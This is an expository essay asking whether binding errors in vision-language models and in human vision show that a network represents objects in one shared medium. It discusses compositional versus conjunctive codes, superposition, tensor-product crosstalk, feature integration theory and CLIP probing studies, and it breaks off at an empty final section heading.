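# Do binding errors show that a neural network represents everything in one shared medium?

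## What binding errors are and what a shared medium could mean

A binding error is a mistake about which features belong to which object. For example, someone who sees a red square beside a green circle for a fraction of a second will sometimes report a red circle. Neural networks that describe images make the same mistake. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) uses this scene to illustrate how vision-language models (networks that take in or produce both images and text) go wrong when a picture holds several objects.

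When a network attributes the square's red to the circle, the error seems to be a clue to how it represents the scene. Information about the two objects may have mixed because the network represents everything in one shared medium. Or the network may have separate parts that never properly joined colour to shape. Choosing between these explanations requires careful definitions, because several different mistakes can pass for binding errors, and "shared" can describe several different arrangements.

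### Misjoined, missed and invented features

Binding means representing which features belong to the same object. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the ability to associate one feature of an object, such as its colour, with its other features, such as its shape and location. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely, using a list of the features present in a scene and a list of the objects present, where an object is a particular combination of features. A scene with a red square and a green circle has the same feature list (red, green, square, circle) as a scene with a green square and a red circle, but a different object list. (If the number of objects is unknown, seven scenes fit this feature list, because any three of the four possible objects, or all four, would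 also supply every feature.) The paper defines binding information as the information a representation contains about the object list.

A binding error assigns a feature to the wrong object. An illusory conjunction is a binding error that combines features present in the scene into an object that is not there, such as a red circle when the only circle is green and something else is red. If the scene also contained a red circle, reporting the green circle as red would still be a binding error, but not an illusory conjunction. When people make these errors, they may have seen a red circle or only reported one. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory* leaves this open with the phrase "phenomenologically perceived, or at least reported".

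Interference is broader than binding error and includes any loss of accuracy about one item caused by the presence of another. Matthey, Bays and Dayan (2015), in *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory*, discuss a memory task that shows the difference. People see several coloured bars for a second, wait a second, and then turn a bar of a given colour to the angle they remember. As the number of bars increases, the answers scatter more widely around the right angle, which is interference without a binding error. Sometimes people give the angle of a different bar, which is a binding error. Networks also get worse in crowded scenes on questions that need no binding. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, asked the model LLaVA-1.5-7B whether particular colours were present in simple drawings of coloured shapes.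 The error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five.

A report of the example scene can be wrong in different ways. "A red circle" joins a feature to the wrong object, "a square and a green circle" omits the square's colour, and "a blue circle" includes a colour that was not in the scene. Research on human vision makes a similar distinction. *Illusory conjunctions* explains that conjunction errors combine features from different stimuli, while feature errors involve a feature that was not there. Of all these errors, only joining a feature to the wrong object looks like something passing from one object to another.

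A plain error rate doesn't show this. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of three to six things of the same kind (cars, cups, people) arranged in order and asked, for example, what colour the leftmost car was. They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another car in the group, and as a hallucination from outside the set if it matched none. LLaVA-1.5-7B misbound on 34% of all questions, Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3% and Gemini-3.5-Flash on 5.8%. Misbinding made up three quarters of LLaVA's wrong answers but under a third of Gemini's, which more often matched nothing in the group.

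With this method, a guess can count as a misbinding, for example when a model can't make out the middle car's colour and answers with a colour from elsewhere in the picture. Xu and colleagues argue that the models weren't guessing uniformly, since 77% to 85% of the misbound answers, depending on the model, came from a direct neighbour. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it seems. Most of their groups had only three members, so a random pick from the other two would land on a neighbour two times in three. The problem is worse with the red square and green circle, because if red and green are the only answers allowed, every wrong colour is the other object's colour.

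### Sixteen features or sixty-four objects

Whether a network can wrongly assign red to the circle depends on how it encodes objects. A compositional code builds each object from reusable feature representations, such as one for red and one for square. A conjunctive code has a separate representation for each combination, so "red square" and "red circle" are two different items. Huang and colleagues tested networks on images with 8 colours and 8 shapes. A compositional code needs 8 + 8 = 16 feature representations to cover these, while a conjunctive code needs 8 × 8 = 64 object representations. With eight textures added, the numbers become 24 and 512.

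Frankland, Webb and colleagues, in *No Coincidence, George*, argue that this economy comes with a second benefit, generalisation. A system with reusable parts can represent a combination it has never encountered, and what it learns about red squares can carry over to other red things. The drawback is interference. In a conjunctive code, the example scene activates "red square" and "green circle" but not "red circle", so the pairings are clear. In a compositional code, the scene activates red, green, square and circle, and unless something extra records the pairings, the result is what Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call an "indiscriminate bag of features".

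Real systems can sit between these extremes. Matthey and colleagues modelled a mixed code, in which most units respond to a single feature and a few respond to combinations, and found that those few could supply just enough binding information to recall the right pairs. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, measured which way one network, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, leans. In a compositional code the vector for a red square should resemble the vector for a red circle more than it resembles the one for a green circle. In a conjunctive code it should resemble neither. They showed the model one object at a time and compared the resulting vectors. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional ideal and at 0.63 with the conjunctive one. (Both ideals make identical objects the most alike, so some correlation with each is to be expected.)

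### From picture to tokens

Many vision-language models that answer questions about images have the three parts that Chodavarapu describes. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and word vectors in a single sequence and produces the answer.

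The vector for one patch is a spatial token. In the three models that Savietto and colleagues studied, an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens. Inside the language model of one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, each token consists of 3,584 numbers. The red square would fall mainly on some tokens and the green circle on others, although the encoder has by then mixed some information between patches. None of the three parts is designed specifically for binding. Pairing the right colour with the right shape depends on attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from other tokens, weighted by a computed match between them.

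Some networks compress the image much further. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole caption. The image vector is pooled, either taken from a special summary token or averaged over the spatial tokens, so the square and the circle no longer have separate positions in it. Huang and colleagues note that networks like CLIP are commonly trained on pooled vectors, whereas vision-language models that generate text generally use all the spatial tokens.

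### Three things a network could share

"One shared medium" might mean a shared code, a shared store or a shared read-out.

In a shared code, the same directions or units stand for a feature whichever object has it. Two people who keep separate diaries in English share a code, because "red" means the same in both, but ink spilled in one diary can't smudge the other. Savietto and colleagues extracted directions for red and blue in Qwen from synthetic images of coloured shapes, then replaced the red direction with the blue one while the model processed a photograph of a red rose. The model described the rose as blue. A direction found with squares and circles therefore also worked on a photograph of a flower, as a shared code predicts. This doesn't show that the network would keep a rose and a square in the same place.

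A shared store holds several objects at once in the same place, such as one vector or one set of activations. It is like a sheet of paper with two letters written one over the other. Matthey and colleagues base their theory of human memory on this image, the palimpsest. In their theory, a single population of units adds up the activity for every item. They contrast this with theories in which each item has its own storage and only the total activity is limited. A pooled vector is a shared store by construction, but a grid of spatial tokens need not be.

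With a shared read-out, objects may be stored separately but compete for a single retrieval process. That process can report one object's colour as another's even if their stored features never mixed. Attention could fail in a similar way. When Haputhanthri and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL search for a target among other objects, attention went primarily to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Huang and colleagues caution that a separate program trained to decode a network's activations may recover correct pairings that the network's own read-out cannot access.

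These kinds of sharing can occur separately. Suppose a panel has 64 lamps, one for every combination of colour and shape. Lighting the lamps for "red square" and "green circle" stores both objects at once without ambiguity, so the panel is a shared store without a shared code. The diaries have a shared code without a shared store. Evidence for one kind of sharing is therefore not evidence for another, though the usual vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Savietto and colleagues write of concepts that clash "within a shared latent space". Two maps drawn to the same grid also share a space, in the sense that their coordinates can be compared, but they are still separate sheets of paper. Similarly, 256 tokens are comparable because they all have the same 3,584 dimensions, but this does not show whether their contents mix.

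### Unity, and three readings of the errors

A single unified view of the scene would require more than "one medium" in any of these senses. It would require representational unity, which means that contents are joined into one integrated representation rather than merely coexisting in a system. Suppose one part of a network represents a red square on the left and another part represents a green circle on the right. Both contents exist in the network, but representational unity would require something that combines them, such as a representation of the red square as being to the left of the green circle.

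The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) distinguishes representational unity from access unity, in which contents are jointly available for reasoning and report, and from phenomenal unity, in which a subject experiences the contents together. The entry presents all of these as relations between conscious states, but it allows that access and representational unity can coherently apply to a being without any experience, so one can ask about them in a network without first deciding whether it is conscious. When several qualities are presented as qualities of the same object, the entry calls this objectual unity, and a mistaken "red circle" bears most directly on this kind. Greff and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that "binding problem" can also mean the puzzle of how a single experience arises from processing spread across the brain.

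One reading of binding errors is that they show a single medium, because many objects compete within one representational space. In the closest published argument, Campbell and colleagues reason that a conjunctive code would keep objects from interfering with one another, so models that make binding errors must have compositional representations. They draw no conclusion about unity. The opposite reading is that the errors show fragmentation, meaning that different parts of a system hold the contents and do not adequately combine them. The human visual system provides a model for this reading. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* describes how separate areas represent colour and shape, and attention has to bring the two together. A third position is that the errors don't settle whether the system is unified or fragmented, since a mistaken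 report of a red circle could come from one store whose contents overlap or from separate stores with a faulty link between them.

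## The case that interference reveals one shared medium

If a network kept the red square and the green circle completely apart, all the way from the picture to the answer, the square's red could not end up on the circle. The view that binding errors reveal a single medium starts from this thought. Its first part is a short argument:

1. If a network kept its objects wholly apart at every stage, features of one object could not pass into its description of another.
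2. Features of one object do pass into networks' descriptions of another.
3. So at some stage the objects share something.

The first premise is hard to deny if "every stage" includes the process that retrieves the answer. The second is less secure, because some of the errors may be guesses, in which nothing has passed between the objects. If guessing doesn't account for all of the errors, the conclusion follows, but it is weak because "something" could be a code, a store or a read-out.

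Interference could even come from a stray connection between parts that are otherwise separate. Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, describe a case like this for tasks instead of objects. Two tasks with different inputs and different outputs can still disrupt each other if the network has also learned a third task that maps the input of one to the output of the other. The stimulus for the first task then also triggers a response that competes with the response to the second.

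### From errors to reusable features

Campbell and colleagues argue more specifically that the objects share a compositional code, since a conjunctive code would keep them from interfering. They call this implication surprising. It treats the failure to pair features correctly as evidence that the network has learned reusable ones. They suggest that the models may have learned such a code because their training data was so large and varied that they had to generalise. Most of the models they tested were proprietary, so they had to infer the representations from the models' answers instead of examining them directly.

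Their explanation also requires the same representations to encode several objects at once, because a compositional code alone causes no errors. A network that described the square, cleared its activations and then described the circle could use the same colour units both times without mixing anything up.

An argument for unity would have to add two more steps:

4. What the objects share is a single store that holds all of them at once.
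5. A network that holds all its objects in a single store represents them as one integrated scene.

Campbell and colleagues trace the binding problem to "a shared set of representational resources". This leaves step 4 open, because a resource could be a group of units, a vector or a retrieval process. They don't take step 5 either, so their paper is an argument for a unified system only if the reader adds both steps.

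### How addition loses the pairing

The best support for step 4 comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a network has four units, for red, green, square and circle in that order, and represents a scene by adding up the patterns of the objects in it. A red square and a green circle give (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1). A green square and a red circle give (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1), which is also (1, 1, 1, 1). Because the totals are identical, no later process can work out from the total which scene the network was given.

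In Frankland and colleagues' terms, the total keeps the first-order statistics of the scene (which features occur and how often) but loses the higher-order statistics (which features occur together). The loss grows quickly with the number of objects. Five objects with five different colours and five different shapes allow 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings, and all 120 produce the same total.

This problem is decades older than vision-language models. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, von der Malsburg credits the classic illustration to a 1961 book by Frank Rosenblatt. The illustration also has four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron that should detect a square in the upper half can only check whether "square" and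 "upper" are active together. If there is a triangle above and a square below, all four neurons are active, so the output neuron responds even though the square is in the lower half. Von der Malsburg describes the features of all the objects as fusing into "one indistinct whole" and calls this the superposition catastrophe, a term from a chapter he published in 1987. He had already objected in *The correlation theory of brain function* (1981) that conventional brain theory offered no way to express relations between active cells, such as their representing parts of the same object.

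In Rosenblatt's example, the ambiguity arises because the square neuron responds to a square in any place. This lets it recognise a square in a new place, but it also means that its activity carries no information about where the square is. Giving every combination its own neuron would remove the ambiguity, but von der Malsburg points out that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons. He proposes instead that neurons representing the same object fire in synchrony, while those representing different objects fire at different times. Objects could then share neurons without merging, but they would have to take turns, which limits how many can be represented in a fraction of a second. If this works, sharing neurons produces errors only if the mechanism that keeps the objects apart also fails.

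The superposition catastrophe is the purest version of the single-medium view, because the objects share one set of activations and the errors come from that sharing. But it predicts far more errors than current networks make. With three cars of three different colours, a model that kept only the sum of their features would name another car's colour two times in three. Even the weakest model that Xu and colleagues tested misbound only about half as often. These networks keep a good deal of information about which features belong together, so the argument needs a kind of mixing that loses less of it.

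### Tensor products and crosstalk

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) proposed one such scheme, which binds a variable to its value by multiplication. For example, the variable can be a colour and the value a shape, each represented as a vector. Each unit multiplies one element of the variable's vector by one element of the value's vector, and adds up these products over all the variable-value pairs. The multiplication is called a tensor product and is written ⊗.

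Let red be (1, 0) and green (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The product of a colour and a shape is a two-by-two grid, with a row for each element of the colour and a column for each element of the shape. The scene red⊗square + green⊗circle has 1s at the top left and bottom right, while green⊗square + red⊗circle has them at the top right and bottom left. Multiplying before adding keeps the two scenes distinct, even though both objects still use the same four units.

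To find which shape is red, the network multiplies the grid by the vector for red. This gives the sum of the objects' shape vectors, each weighted by how well that object's colour matches red. The weight is the dot product of the two colour vectors (multiply them element by element and add up the results), which is 1 for red with itself and 0 for red with green. The answer is therefore 1 × square + 0 × circle, which is square.

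This clean result requires red and green to be orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is 0. Suppose instead that they are vectors of length 1 about 73 degrees apart, so that their dot product is 0.3. The same query now returns square + 0.3 circle, with the 0.3 coming from the green circle. Square is still clearly the stronger answer. A second green circle raises the false answer to 0.6 and a third to 0.9, at which point a little random noise could make it the stronger one. With four green circles the false answer reaches 1.2 against 1 for the true one, and a read-out that picks the stronger answer will report a red circle. If the four green objects had four different shapes, none of them a square, each would contribute 0.3 to a different false answer, and square would still be clearly the strongest. Crosstalk of this kind therefore depends on what the other objects are as well as their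 number.

Total ambiguity and graded crosstalk may produce the same mistaken "red circle", but they differ in whether the pairing of colour and shape survives. Plain addition removes it from the representation entirely, while tensor binding with overlapping colours preserves it, so a better query can recover it. The vector (red − 0.3 green) / 0.91 has a dot product of exactly 1 with red and exactly 0 with green. Used in place of red, it returns square alone, even with four green circles in the scene. A system that stores every pairing can therefore still make crosstalk errors when its read-out doesn't correct for the overlap.

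In the orthogonal case, the objects share a code, since one vector for red serves any red thing, and they share a store, yet no errors occur. So even if errors are a sign of sharing, their absence doesn't show that the objects are represented separately. Campbell and colleagues predict that if extra training on scenes with several objects reduces the binding problem, it will do so by eliminating compositional representations, and generalisation will suffer. But a network could also improve by correcting its queries, or by moving its colour vectors closer to orthogonal, and either change would leave it with reusable features.

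### Why a system would accept the cost

Making the colour vectors orthogonal can limit generalization. Frankland and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that red berries are poisonous and comes across orange ones. If the code for orange resembles the code for red, the person will be wary of the orange berries too. Frankland and colleagues call this kind of code semantic and distinguish it from a compositional code. Both kinds help a system deal with unfamiliar things by representing different items in similar ways, but this similarity makes the items harder to tell apart when the system has to handle several at once. Frankland and colleagues call this problem the "curse of generalization".

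The George in their title is the psychologist George Miller, who observed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory and can distinguish only about seven tones by pitch. Miller could not convince himself that the similarity was more than a coincidence. Frankland and colleagues argue that both limits result from codes built for generalisation. They illustrate how prone to error such codes can be with 1,000 items ordered along a single dimension, each with a 1,000-bit code. If similar items get similar codes, neighbours differ by one bit, so a single flipped bit is enough to turn one item into the next. Codes chosen without regard to similarity could differ in hundreds of bits.

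They also simulated the trade-off, with items that combined two features, each with 256 possible values. In a similarity test, the simulated system had to pick which of two items was closer to a probe. In an identification test, it received one feature of an item and had to report the other. A wrong answer in this test was a feature of another item in the set, so it amounted to a binding error. Broader similarity between codes improved performance on the similarity test up to a point but worsened identification throughout. With almost no similarity between codes, the system could transmit the full 8 bits needed to identify one item among 256. As similarity increased, performance for sets of every size converged on a range with a ceiling of about 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight items.

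This simulation kept each item's features together as a bound pair, so missing bindings didn't cause the limit. It also never added the items together. It scored each item's resemblance to the probe, with a little noise, and retrieved items in proportion to their scores. The errors came from a shared code and competition at retrieval, without any shared store. Frankland and colleagues also built two neural models that do have a shared store. One keeps all the items of a display in the same set of connection weights, and the other adds up their tensor products in one population of units. Precision fell in much the same way in both as the number of items grew. Capacity limits appear with or without a shared store, so finding them in a network is poor evidence for step 4.

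The trade-off depends on noise. If the system could compare items with perfect precision, it could make its codes very distinct and still detect the faint similarities that generalisation requires. Frankland and colleagues learned this partly by accident. An earlier version of their simulation had no added noise but still showed the trade-off, because the computer's rounding of very small numbers had the same effect as noise.

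In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) derive exact formulas for a simplified version of the problem. They treat each stimulus as a point in a space with distances, such as a hue on the colour circle, and have the system compare a probe with each of the n items it holds. In the simplest case, an item scores 1 if it lies within a fixed distance of the probe and 0 otherwise. The system chooses an item with a probability equal to its share of the total score, or at random if every score is 0. Let b be the fraction of the space within that fixed distance of a point, assumed to be the same for every point. A large b means that the system treats many stimuli as alike.

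With two items, the probability of picking the one closer to a new probe is 1/2 + b − b², which rises from 50% when b is 0 to a peak of 75% when b is 1/2. If the probe is one of the two items, the probability of identifying it is 1 − b/2, which is 100% when b is 0 but only 75% when b is 1/2, the best value for generalisation.

The formula for n items takes two steps. The right item always scores 1, and each of the other n − 1 items also scores 1 with probability b. If k of them do, the system is choosing blindly among k + 1 candidates and is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over all the possible values of k gives

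probability of correct identification = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb).

When n is large, (1 − b)ⁿ is close to 0 and the formula reduces to 1/(nb). Doubling the number of items then halves the accuracy, which is the 1/n result. Smaller numbers of items give these values:

| Items held | Correct if b = 0.1 | Correct if b = 0.5 | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% | 25% |
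| 8 | 71% | 25% | 13% |
| 16 | 51% | 13% | 6% |

Nurisso and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why large models struggle with scenes of many objects, but their experiments support the trade-off better than they support this explanation. When they trained a small network to judge which points on a circle were close together, it developed its own cut-off distance and reached a trade-off like the predicted one. (The all-or-nothing score gave only a rough match, while a score that declines steadily with distance fitted well.) When they trained an image classifier on photographs of birds, putting more weight on judging which species were close relatives made it worse at identifying species. In their test of vision-language models, however, the models only had to say which of four shapes was nearest to a red cross. Accuracy dropped beyond a certain distance, as expected if similarity has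 a limited range, but the test didn't measure how identification declines as objects are added.

The theory is also limited by its assumption that representations have no parts. Each item is a single point, so the system can mistake one whole item for another but can't wrongly combine a red square and a green circle into a red circle. Since the theory predicts interference without reusable features, it can't show that interference comes from them.

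### Whether conjunctive codes can interfere

This is a problem for the inference from errors to compositional codes, which assumes that a conjunctive code would produce no interference. That is true of the panel of 64 lamps, one for each combination of colour and shape. Frankland and colleagues similarly describe conjunctive codes as "in the limit" equally distant from one another. But units in a real network may be far from that limit. A unit that responds most strongly to red circles may also respond somewhat to other red things and other circles.

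Suppose that each unit responds with strength 1 to its own combination, with strength a to an object that shares one feature with it, and not at all to an object that shares neither. If the scene contains a red square and a green circle, the units for those two combinations respond with strength 1. The red-circle unit responds with strength 2a, because the square adds a for its colour and the circle adds a for its shape. If a is 0.3, that response is 0.6, and some noise could push it above the response to a real object. If a is 0.5, the response is 1, so its strength doesn't distinguish the absent red circle from the objects that are there. The blue-triangle unit doesn't respond in either case. So a conjunctive code with broad tuning can produce illusory conjunctions from the features in the scene, just as a compositional code would.

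Noise alone can also cause errors in a conjunctive code, but the errors follow a different pattern. A random fault that lit one of the panel's 62 dark lamps would light "red circle" or "green square" about 3% of the time (2 in 62). In the other 97% of cases, the phantom object would have at least one feature that wasn't in the scene. If a network's phantoms were mostly recombinations, it would be very unlikely to have a strict conjunctive code with random faults, though it might still have a conjunctive code with broad tuning.

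A defender of the inference can reply, with some justification, that broad tuning is already partly compositional. When a is 0.5, each unit's response is the average of a colour match and a shape match, so the whole panel contains no more information than separate colour and shape units would. As a rises from 0 to 0.5, the code changes gradually from conjunctive to compositional. But the reply saves the premise by narrowing "conjunctive" to codes in which objects with a common feature have nothing in common in their representations. The errors then show only that the network's code is not of that kind. They don't show that it has a separate, reusable representation of red. The similarities that Haputhanthri and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-VL don't show this either, since broadly tuned conjunctive units would also make a red square's representation more like a red circle's than a green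 circle's.

So the step from binding errors to compositional codes is an inference to the best explanation, and it depends on how the alternatives compare on other grounds. The strongest of these grounds is probably von der Malsburg's point that combinations outnumber neurons, so many combinations would have no neuron of their own. If models can describe objects in combinations that were absent from their training, reusable features explain this more easily than an enormous stock of units broadly tuned to combinations. That would be a good reason to accept a shared code, but it wouldn't support step 4, because a network can use the same reusable features in many separate places.

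## The case that binding errors reveal fragmentation

Psychologists studied illusory conjunctions long before anyone found them in neural networks, and took them as evidence that visual representation is divided. If the visual system can assign a red square's color to a circle, it must at some stage represent "red" separately from "square".

### Coloured letters between two digits

Treisman and Schmidt published the classic experiments in 1982, in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. In one, they flashed a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. People had to report the digits before naming the letters and their colours, which kept them from attending to each letter in turn. Treisman gives the exposure as about 200 milliseconds in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. People joined the colour of one letter to the shape of another on about a third of trials,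 nearly as often as they paired colour and shape correctly.

Some of these reports could be misperceptions, in which someone mistakes green for red rather than taking the red from another letter. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes another of the experiments, which helps estimate how many. People looked for a target such as a red N among three coloured letters, and found it 68% of the time when it was there. In "conjunction" displays the N was green and an X was red, so moving the red from the X to the N would produce the target. In "feature" displays the N was green and nothing was red. People wrongly reported the target in 35% of the conjunction displays and 22% of the feature displays. Misperceived colours should be about equally common in both kinds of display, so the extra 13 percentage points of errors seem to depend on the red of the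 X.

Treisman explained these errors with feature integration theory, which she and Gelade had already set out in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980). In this theory, the visual system first registers simple features across the whole scene at once, in separate maps for colours, orientations and so on. The map for red signals that something is red, but doesn't specify its shape or make its location available. Attention then selects one location on a master map connected to all the feature maps, retrieves the features registered there, and joins them into one object. When attention can't settle on each object in turn, the system registers red, green, N and X, but not which colour goes with which letter.

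The theory also explains why some things are harder to find than others. When people look for a green item among items of other colors, adding more items doesn't slow them down. But when they look for a green T among green Hs and brown Ts, each extra item adds about 60 milliseconds to the search, as if they had to check the items one by one. Treisman acknowledges that people find some combinations of very distinct features considerably faster.

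The result that best supports fragmentation is that colours moved as easily between different shapes as between similar ones. People were as likely to mistakenly give a large triangle the blue of a small outlined circle as the blue of another large triangle. If the visual system had stored that blue only as part of a small, outlined, blue circle, it should have moved more easily between similar shapes. Treisman calls this strong evidence for modularity.

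Critics have since questioned the role of attention in these experiments. *Illusory conjunctions* points out that the conditions with and without an attentional load also differed in exposure time, while *Demystifying visual awareness* attributes the errors to a task too complex to do all at once. Both criticisms concern the cause of the errors and leave intact the evidence that colours can become detached from their shapes.

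### A patient with ten seconds to look

A patient called R.M. made the same errors without any time pressure. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, he had a stroke in 1991, at age 54, and a second one about seven months later. The strokes damaged both sides of his posterior parietal cortex, which helps process where things are. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described his case in 1995. When they showed him a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X.

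*The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (1997) reports that R.M. made many such errors even when he was looking directly at one of the letters and had as long as ten seconds to respond, fifty times the exposure in the digit experiment. He could still recognise letters and colours, and Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, note that his strokes had spared the temporal lobes, which are important for recognising objects. Feature integration theory would predict this pattern if his feature maps were intact but his ability to select a place was damaged. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind* quotes Treisman as saying that brief exposures and overloaded attention give normal people "the same problem" as R.M.

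R.M.'s case doesn't isolate the joining of features as neatly as this suggests. He also had severe difficulty locating things, reaching for them and seeing more than one at a time. His yellow X could therefore have come from an error about where the yellow was, even if the step that joins features at a given place worked normally.

### Vision without separate modules

In *Beyond binding*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) reject the assumption behind this case, that the visual cortex processes colour, shape and motion in separate modules. They argue that the binding problem may be an artefact of this assumption. In their view, visual areas respond to patterns of features that tend to occur together in nature, such as the colours and textures of leaves, so the brain does not have to put separate features back together.

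Part of Scholte and de Haan's evidence comes from more than 300 stroke patients, whom they tested on eight visual features, including colour, shape and motion. They found no consistent relationship between trouble with a feature and damage to a particular region, even for the regions that neuroscientists usually associate with colour and motion. They also reproduced the known link between damage to early visual cortex and loss of part of the visual field, so the study could detect at least some effects of location. Scholte and de Haan also re-examine famous cases of patients who had supposedly lost a single ability. M.S., often cited as a case of pure colour blindness, also had trouble recognising objects and faces and telling textures apart.

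All this counts heavily against the idea of one brain area per feature. It counts less against Treisman, who wrote that the modules "need not necessarily be anatomically separate" and proposed only that they function separately. Neurons in the same area can do different jobs. Reynolds and Desimone describe neurons in the visual areas V2 and V4 that respond to an object's orientation regardless of its colour, and others that respond to its colour regardless of its shape. Many neurons respond to mixtures of features, but a swap may require only partial separation.

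Scholte and de Haan also attribute illusory conjunctions to the experimental displays, which flash up arbitrary combinations of colour and shape and so deprive the visual system of the regularities it normally relies on. That may well be why these errors are common in the laboratory and seem rare elsewhere, but it doesn't explain how the red of the X gets to the N. If the visual system represented red only as part of a red X, there would be no separate red to attach to the N, however odd the display.

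They also claim that deep neural networks "do not suffer from the binding problem" because these networks never separate an object's features. This is wrong about the networks' behaviour, since vision-language models often misbind, but it could be partly right about what happens inside them. A network might keep colour and shape together in its image representation and make binding errors for some other reason, and there is good evidence that CLIP does this.

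### Two vectors that don't match

CLIP encodes images and text separately, then scores a caption by the cosine similarity between its pooled vector and the image's. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on images of two objects, each paired with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the swapped caption would describe an orange triangle and a blue square. CLIP chose the correct caption between 50% and 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

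They then looked for the missing pairings in each vector separately. For every kind of object, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of a vector's elements, to identify that object's colour or other attribute. They left CLIP itself unchanged and tested the probes on combinations held out of the probes' training. The images were artificial and came from three sets, CLEVR, which shows simple coloured solids, and two sets of scenes with animals.

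| Image set | Correct caption chosen | Attribute recovered from image vector | Attribute recovered from text vector | Probe guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% | 25% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 12% |

Random guessing is too easy a standard for the probes, because a vector that only listed the scene's features would still narrow the cube's colour down to the two colours present, and a probe could be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained new encoders to detect which attributes were present without associating them with objects. Probes recovered the right attribute from these encoders' image vectors 66% of the time and from their text vectors 85% of the time. CLIP does better, but 85% is far more than a pure list should allow, so encoders seem to preserve some pairings even when their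 training doesn't reward it. The probes show that CLIP's vectors contain the pairings, but not that CLIP uses them.

If the information is there but the comparison doesn't use it, changing the comparison should help. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation on captions with swapped attributes and applied it to CLIP's text vectors. This improved CLIP's matching on real photographs without changing either encoder.

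In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) investigated how one vector can represent two objects. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes containing it, then tried to reconstruct each scene's vector by adding the vectors of its two objects. When they took the objects' positions into account, these sums explained 92% of the variation in the text vectors and 77% to 84% in the image vectors, depending on the image set. For an encoder with random weights, the sums explained 69% for text and 53% on the one image set for which they report this result, so some of this structure requires no learning.

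The sums can also be edited. Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added the vector for an object that differed in a single feature, for example replacing a red cube with a blue one. With CLIP's vectors for CLEVR images, the result matched the correct new scene essentially every time.

So a CLIP vector is a shared store that holds both objects as a sum. Adding the objects destroyed the pairings in the four-unit example of the superposition catastrophe, but the pairings survive here, so the vector for a red cube must contain something besides a part for red and a part for cube. Uselis and colleagues found that a simple neural network couldn't predict the objects' vectors from their features. The relationship changed from one combination to the next, as if CLIP had memorised each combination individually. The researchers infer that this probably kept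 the two encoders from learning the same rule for building objects out of features.

A small example shows how this could produce a tie between the captions. Suppose both encoders use the same vectors for red, green, square and circle, but each adds its own vector for every combination, such as "red square". Suppose also that all these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Each encoder then represents a scene with a red square and a green circle as the sum of six vectors, four for the features and two for the combinations. The image shares only the four feature vectors with the correct caption, and it shares the same four with the swapped caption. The dot product is 4 in both cases, and every scene vector has length √6, so both cosine similarities are 4/6, or 0.67. A linear transformation that turned the text encoder's combination vectors into the image encoder's would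 raise the similarity to 1 for the correct caption and leave it at 4/6 for the swapped one.

In this example, the error comes from too little sharing. The two encoders share a code for individual features, such as colours and shapes, but each has its own code for combinations of them. Both represent the combinations accurately, but only the features match when their representations are compared.

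Uselis and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on artificial scenes. After training on enough of the possible combinations, the image and text encoders could match objects in new combinations. The successful models combined features by multiplying them, as Smolensky's tensor products do, instead of only adding them. Like CLIP, these models produce one vector for each input, so it is hard to blame CLIP's failure on the pooled vector alone. The result supports the explanation that CLIP's encoders lack a common rule.

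CLIP's binding errors are the strongest case for fragmentation in a network, because probes can find the correct pairing of features in both the image encoder and the text encoder. But the division is between images and text, not between colour and shape as in Treisman's theory. CLIP's designers also built it in, since the two encoders exchange no information before the final comparison. A model that passes image tokens into a language model doesn't keep images and text separate until the end, so its errors need a separate explanation.

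### Colours in one tray, shapes in another

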